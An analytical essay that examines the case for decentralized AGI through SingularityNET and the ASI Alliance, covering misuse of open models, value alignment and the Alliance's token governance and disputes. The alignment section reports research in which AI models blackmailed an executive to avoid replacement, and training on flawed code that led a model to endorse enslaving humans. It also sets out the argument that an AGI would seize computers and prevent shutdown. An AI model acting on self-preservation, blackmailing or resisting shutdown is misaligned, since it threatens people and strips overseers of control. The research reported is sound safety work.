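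INTELLECT-1 is a closer test of Adams's proposal. Prime Intellect and its partners trained this language model in 2024 on computers spread across several countries. That November it scored 100 on Epoch AI's index, a level Meta's LLaMA-13B had reached 21 months earlier, while the best closed models scored about 136. INTELLECT-1 was a small early experiment, and its result is two years old in a fast-moving field, but it gives no evidence that spreading the work out makes it faster.

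Money is the main obstacle. Epoch AI attributes most AI progress to scale and estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Companies' own spending largely drives the growth that Adams expects to leave them behind. Volunteers can contribute ideas and code, as they did with Linux, but a project also needs money for chips.

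A public body could pay for open AI development. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The project had no single commercial owner and needed no token. Adams told BeInCrypto that democratic AI would be possible without blockchain, but would take much more engineering, time and expense.

### Open to misuse

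Openness has clear safety benefits. Independent researchers can look for flaws that a company missed or preferred to hide, and users don't depend on one supplier's goodwill. But an open release also helps people who want to do harm. The developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded or see what anyone does with them, and a skilled user can often train away the model's refusals.

Goertzel concedes much of this. He told crypto.news that his team might launch a decentralized AGI with open-source code, running on machines in 50 countries, and that leaders such as Trump, Xi or Putin could then "fork it for military purposes", or copy the code and develop their own version. His examples were drones to replace marines and robot police to suppress protests. Adams fears these owners in step 3, but under step 4 they would get the technology for free.

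Advocates of openness reply that secrecy offers limited protection. Governments can buy closed models or build their own, and thieves can steal them. Meanwhile, smaller countries and independent researchers go without. Open models also help defenders, who can use them to find and fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit.

This reply is stronger where defenders can act quickly. In cybersecurity, a lag of six or seven months gives software companies time to search their products for vulnerabilities with the best closed models before attackers get an open model of similar strength. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer than misusing a model.

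Openness also conflicts with the community governance that Adams wants. If members of the network voted to forbid military use, the rule could bind the services the network runs, but an army with its own copy of a model could ignore it. To enforce the rule, the network would have to keep the strongest models under its control, which would make it less open than Adams proposes.

### What the AGI itself would want

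Adams's fifth step concerns the AGI's own values. She told Waters she wanted its decisions to reflect "the broadest possible range of human input and diversity". She told Silicon Luxembourg about a training layer on the blockchain where millions of people would contribute their ethical views. She also said the explicit rules in SingularityNET's neural-symbolic approach would let developers program the right ethics.

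A wide range of contributors would probably catch some problems that a small team in one country would miss. But a larger group also brings more disagreements. If 60% of contributors think an AI should report a user who confesses to a crime and 40% think it should keep the confession secret, someone must decide whether the majority wins, whether the answer varies by country, or whether some rights can't be overridden by a vote.

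Even if people agreed completely on an AGI's values, they would still face the harder problem of getting it to adopt them. Training can reward a system for giving answers people approve of, but the answers alone don't show whether it shares the values behind them or has only learned what earns approval. Rodriguez describes the problem as unsolved in the introduction to the Kokotajlo interview.

Adams has relayed Goertzel's estimate that there is a 0% chance of a "Terminator" scenario, in which machines turn on humanity. She had earlier said that nobody can fully predict how an AGI will behave. The earlier statement is much easier to defend, because a probability of exactly zero means that no future evidence could change the estimate. Goertzel is more careful in *The crusade against the oligopolies*, where he calls democratic control "by far our best bet" for AGI that develops "mostly cooperatively"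 with humanity.

He may mean only that an AGI would have no reason to hate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both made the standard counterargument, that an AGI could harm people without hating them. Suppose the network asks an AGI to cure a cancer as fast as possible. More computers would help, so it has a reason to take them from other users. It can't finish the work if someone switches it off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Pursuing even this admirable goal therefore conflicts with what people want.

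Researchers have produced this kind of behavior in experiments. For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did so in 79%. These results show that a model can threaten people to protect itself without being told to, and that publishing its weights doesn't prevent this. The scenario was contrived to leave the models few other options, so the rates don't predict how often models blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

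Another experiment is directly relevant to the plan to let millions of people train an AGI. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a fairly small set of about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. An open training layer would need some way to detect such contributions, whether from careless people or attackers.

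Adams could reply that these were LLMs and that Hyperon's explicit logic would make its goals easier to inspect. That might help an auditor notice a dangerous goal. But a readable goal can still conflict with human interests, as in the cancer example, and the neural networks inside a neural-symbolic system could learn bad behavior just as any others could.

Spreading ownership determines who may give an AGI instructions and who shares the profits, but not whether the AGI will follow those instructions. It could also make a mistake harder to correct. A company can shut down its own data center. Part of the appeal of a network running in 50 countries is that a dictator would find it difficult to seize, but if the AGI began to do harm, its operators in all those countries would have to agree to switch it off.

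## How decentralized governance has worked at SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

Whether operators in 50 countries could agree to switch off a dangerous AGI depends on how their network makes decisions. Adams told Waters that in decentralized AI everything is "governed by the community itself", and that SingularityNET has "ethics, checks, and safeguards built into every stage of the process". She gave data governance and development as example stages, but did not describe any of the checks or name anyone who could stop a project that failed one.

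The ASI Alliance is the best evidence of how community governance works in practice. Since 2024 its members have merged their tokens, admitted a new partner, lost a founding one and gone to court. Token holders voted on the merger and the new partner, but directors and the holders of a few cryptographic keys made most of the other big decisions.

### The merger votes of 2024

SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, proposed the merger in March 2024. Fetch.ai builds software agents that act for their users, and Ocean Protocol builds tools for sharing and selling data. In their proposal, *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Superintelligence Alliance*, the three promised to put the merger to all three communities and made it conditional on majority approval.

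The ASI Alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* sets out the "one token one vote" rule under which SingularityNET's token holders voted in early April. Someone with 50,000 AGIX had 50,000 votes, whether the tokens were on Cardano or Ethereum. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a "significant majority" voted in favor, but gives no turnout or vote count.

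Fetch.ai's results are much more detailed. Its holders voted on three proposals. The figures below come from Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024), pages on a site that tracks votes on the Fetch.ai blockchain.

| Proposal | Turnout | FET in favor | FET against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start converting FET to the new token | 44.81% | 247,049,552 | 455,831 | 99.81% |
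| Merge AGIX | 43.79% | 240,798,390 | 1,076,131 | 99.55% |
| Merge OCEAN | 43.74% | 240,991,582 | 586,865 | 99.75% |

Each proposal needed a turnout of at least 40%, measured in tokens rather than people. The percentages imply that about 552 million tokens were eligible, so a valid vote needed about 221 million. The proposal to merge OCEAN exceeded that by about 21 million, so a few large holders could have blocked it by not voting.

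The number of people who took part is unknown and may be small. Fetch.ai's blockchain belongs to the Cosmos family, in which holders can entrust their tokens to validators, the operators who maintain the ledger. If a holder doesn't vote, the validator's vote counts for those tokens by default. Some of the 247 million votes may therefore have come from tokens whose owners never looked at the proposal.

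Ocean's holders apparently entered the Alliance without the vote that the founders had promised them. Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), which announced the result on April 16, listed only Fetch.ai and SingularityNET as the communities that had voted. CoinGape also noted Ocean's absence from the voting.

The merger turned each AGIX into 0.43335 of the new token, while FET converted one for one. Someone with 10,000 AGIX would receive 4,333.5 new tokens, worth $8,667 at $2 each, and would break even if AGIX had been trading at about 87 cents. The conversion began on July 1, later than the "coming weeks" Fetch.ai had announced in April.

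### What the council can do

The founders chose the Alliance's leaders before anyone voted. Their proposal named Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy as Ocean's representatives. Token holders could accept the merger with this council or reject the whole plan.

According to the ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance*, the council will "monitor and guide the operations" of the merged token network, while the founding organizations remain separate entities. The description includes no elections, terms of office, or procedure for token holders to remove a council member. It also does not give the council an explicit power to stop a member from releasing a dangerous AI system, which would be the closest equivalent to a bank's conduct team blocking a product.

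The Alliance also has a company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd., whose member organizations appoint directors. ASI Alliance's *Team* lists Adams as a board director in the council, so she has had a formal role in governing the network as well as promoting it.

CUDOS, a cloud computing supplier, joined the ASI Alliance in September 2024, according to BH News' *Ocean Protocol Breaks Away from AI Alliance for New Ventures* (2025). The Alliance lists a formal proposal to admit CUDOS and an announcement that it had joined "following community vote". It also lists a proposal to admit another project, PAAL, but no announcement that PAAL was accepted.

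These votes gave token holders power over who joined and what happened to their money. They resemble shareholder votes on a takeover. But shareholders can usually also elect and dismiss directors, and the Alliance's published rules don't give token holders that right.

### Ocean Protocol's departure

The Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance on October 9, 2025, effective immediately. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean wanted independent "tokenomics", meaning its own rules for issuing and distributing a token. Ocean also blamed pressure from Fetch.ai, according to Forkast.

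The remaining directors responded in ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, calling Ocean's conduct an apparent breach of contract and saying it had hurt the token's price. They also suspended the bridge for exchanging OCEAN for FET. About 110 million FET remained unconverted, enough for roughly 250 million OCEAN at the merger rate. The board sought legal advice on letting the community decide what to do with this FET, including whether to destroy it.

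Suspending the bridge may have been a sensible emergency measure, but the board did it without a vote, and it also affected OCEAN holders who had no part in the dispute. A Coin Bureau guide updated in September 2026 still described the bridge as suspended.

The larger dispute is about tokens that Ocean set aside for its community. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* reconstructs the tokens' history from Ocean's own publications. In May 2023 Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, "for community incentives". It put them in a multisig, a wallet that releases funds only when several keyholders sign. Another 77.8 million went to a multisig belonging to oceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that is supposed to manage shared funds through votes on a blockchain.

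In June 2025 oceanDAO set up Ocean Expeditions in the Cayman Islands, with Pon as its sole director, and transferred its assets there. The community wallet's 661 million OCEAN were converted to FET on July 1, which would be about 286 million FET at the merger rate. Ocean put the money raised at about $22.4 million. *Ocean Protocol FET dump* (2025), by the analysis firm Bubblemaps, alleges sales of more than $100 million. The two figures may not cover the same transactions.

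The Alliance asked who had selected the keyholders, when they would face re-election, and which community vote had authorized the conversion and sales. It proposed a review led by neutral contributors. In a post that Bubblemaps collected, Ocean replied that oceanDAO had never been a party to the merger agreement and that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions. Pon separately defended spreading the treasury over 30 wallets.

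Ocean's answer addresses who owns the tokens, but the Alliance was also asking whether the community had agreed to sell them. Ocean Expeditions could lawfully own the tokens without that agreement. A court can settle ownership by reading the contracts. To settle the question of consent, Ocean would have to produce a record of a vote or explain why it didn't need one.

This also reflects badly on the Alliance. Its *Ocean Protocol* had told the public that Ocean's token holders governed the project through OceanDAO, voting on funding and on its plans. After the split, the Alliance asked when OceanDAO had last worked that way. Sheikh, the Alliance's chairman, offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the keyholders. Anyone could inspect the transfers on the blockchain, but it did not show who had signed them. An ordinary holder had little chance of finding out who controlled hundreds of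 millions of tokens if the chairman could not.

The Alliance's questions about selection and re-election are good ones, and its own council should answer them too.

A settlement seemed close on October 24, when Cointelegraph reported, in a post collected by Bubblemaps, that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET. But on November 4 Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in New York against Ocean's founders and organizations, including OceanDAO. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants misled the community about OceanDAO's autonomy, and the disputed sales total 263 million FET.

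The latest development in Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) is from February 2026, when the founders argued that a Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization. There is no known ruling on that argument or on the allegations.

### How ten people outvote 990

Even if keyholders are honest and members vote on every decision, token voting can leave most members powerless. If ten of 1,000 members own 60% of the tokens, and each token carries one vote, those ten win every majority vote on which they agree, however the other 990 vote.

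Low turnout makes this worse. If the smaller holders vote only a quarter of their tokens, they cast 100,000 votes, and two of the ten large holders can outvote them with 120,000.

On the Bubblemaps page on Ocean, visitors can assign tokens to an investigation to make it more prominent. Six had done so, and one of them supplied 83% of the tokens. Little depended on that vote, but in a 2023 study of 21 DAOs, where the stakes are much higher, Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich also found that voting rights were highly concentrated. Their sample included lending services and exchanges, so the finding does not show how concentrated AGIX or FET is.

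Two arguments support one token, one vote. People with more money at stake have more reason to study a proposal, and no one has to prove their identity to vote. The first argument suits decisions about a treasury better than decisions about AGI, because someone who owns no tokens could still lose a job to an AGI or suffer from its misuse. Adams's central argument is that such people should have a say.

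One proposed remedy, quadratic voting, gives each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. In the example, a large holder with 60,000 tokens would have about 245 votes, and a small holder with 404 tokens would have about 20. The 990 small holders would win easily, unless the large holders cheated by dividing their tokens among many wallets.

| Voting rule | Votes of the ten | Votes of the 990 |
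|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Square root of tokens held | 2,449 | about 19,900 |
| Square root, after each of the ten opens 100 wallets | 24,495 | about 19,900 |
| One person, one vote | 10 | 990 |

Preventing the cheating in the third row requires identifying which wallets belong to the same person, and so does giving each person one vote. Many people use blockchains because they don't have to identify themselves, so either reform would make the network less appealing.

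Another remedy is to weight votes by reputation. The vote of a developer whose services had worked reliably for years might count for more than that of a speculator who had just bought tokens. This would reward useful work, but someone has to decide which work counts, and early members could use their high scores to keep newcomers out. It would also give developers more influence than the people their systems affect.

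Goertzel told DL News about the safeguards planned for ASI Chain, the Alliance's own blockchain. A time lock delays an approved change so that users can examine it and perhaps leave. "Optimistic" protections generally let a change go ahead unless someone challenges it in time. The chain would also use delegated proof of stake, in which token holders choose the operators who run it. The time lock and optimistic protections would make a sudden takeover harder, but delegated proof of stake still gives the most votes to those with the most tokens.

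### What Adams promised for 2026

ASI Chain matters to Adams's case because the Alliance intends to use it to put such rules into software. She told Waters that the team aimed to open a public test network by the end of the year and launch fully in the first half of the next. The year was almost certainly 2025, since the Alliance presented the developers' test network at Web Summit in Lisbon that November.

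Both dates slipped. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) still listed the public test network as due in 2026 and the full launch in late 2026 or early 2027. ASI Create, a tool for building agents that Adams had also described as coming soon, had entered a closed trial in February. Such delays are common in software and are weak evidence of whether the design is good. But as of April, the safeguards Goertzel described had not yet been tried on a public test network or used to govern a working network.

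ASI Cloud, which rents out computing power and access to open AI models, is further along. It has left its trial phase, according to a press release in The Defiant, *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta and Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads*. CUDOS supplies the computers and SingularityNET supplies the AI software, so customers depend on two identifiable organizations.

Adams told Waters that ASI Cloud was about 70% cheaper than large providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Noda (2026), in *ASI Alliance Chain Launch*, put the price at half that of AWS. Prices vary with the chip, model and contract length, and neither Adams nor Noda specified a comparable job. ASI Cloud may well be cheaper, but the 70% figure lacks support.

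The way customers sign up is more relevant to governance. In MEXC's *decentralized AI will look more like an open marketplace*, a repost of an interview, Adams promotes wallet-based access with no "KYC barriers". KYC, or "know your customer", is the set of identity checks that banks must make before opening an account. Dropping these checks widens access, because they inconvenience honest customers and exclude some people who lack documents. But banks also use them to detect criminals. Without them, a cloud service will find it harder to keep out someone it has banned for misuse, because that person can return with a new wallet. Adams knows these checks from her banking career, and it would be useful to hear what she thinks should replace them.

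### The Beneficial AGI Summits

SingularityNET has also tried to involve people beyond its token holders. It held its first Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama in early 2024, where participants discussed how AGI could benefit humanity. A summit can include people who would never buy a token, which makes it a better source of ethical views than a token vote. But it has no authority over developers. Its recommendations would bind the network only if the Alliance adopted them as rules, and the Alliance is not known to have done so.

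### Access for auditors and liability for harm

Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an AI agent on the network. One developer wrote the model, a data company supplies the applicants' records, and a third business runs the agent on its computers. An auditor who wanted to test the scores for bias would need the model from the developer, the inputs from the data company and the repayment records from the lender. Each of them could refuse, whereas an executive at a bank that did all this work itself could order its staff to hand everything over.

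ASI Chain might make part of the job easier. Goertzel told DL News that its design should let people verify what code will do before it runs. An auditor could then check that an agent applies its stated lending rule. Verifying the code would not show whether the data were accurate or the rule was fair.

A vote for audits would not be enough either, because token holders can't force an independent developer to hand over a model. SingularityNET could make access for auditors a condition of listing in its marketplace, where it already selects the services. This would probably work, but it would make SingularityNET a gatekeeper that would itself need to be audited.

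The law on who pays for harm is still developing, but an American case shows that decentralization doesn't guarantee immunity. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service. The DAO had no office or agent to receive the lawsuit, so the CFTC delivered it through a help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued without having registered as a company. The judge also ordered the CFTC to serve two token holders after learning that the regulator knew who they were. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $640,000 and close.

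The case gives cautious token holders a reason not to vote, or to hide their names, if voting makes them look like members who share responsibility. Visible people, such as directors and the founders of known companies, are the easiest to sue. An applicant whom the credit-scoring agent wrongly turned down would probably start with the lender, because it has an address and a regulator. The lender could then try to recover any money it paid out from the developer, if it could identify them.
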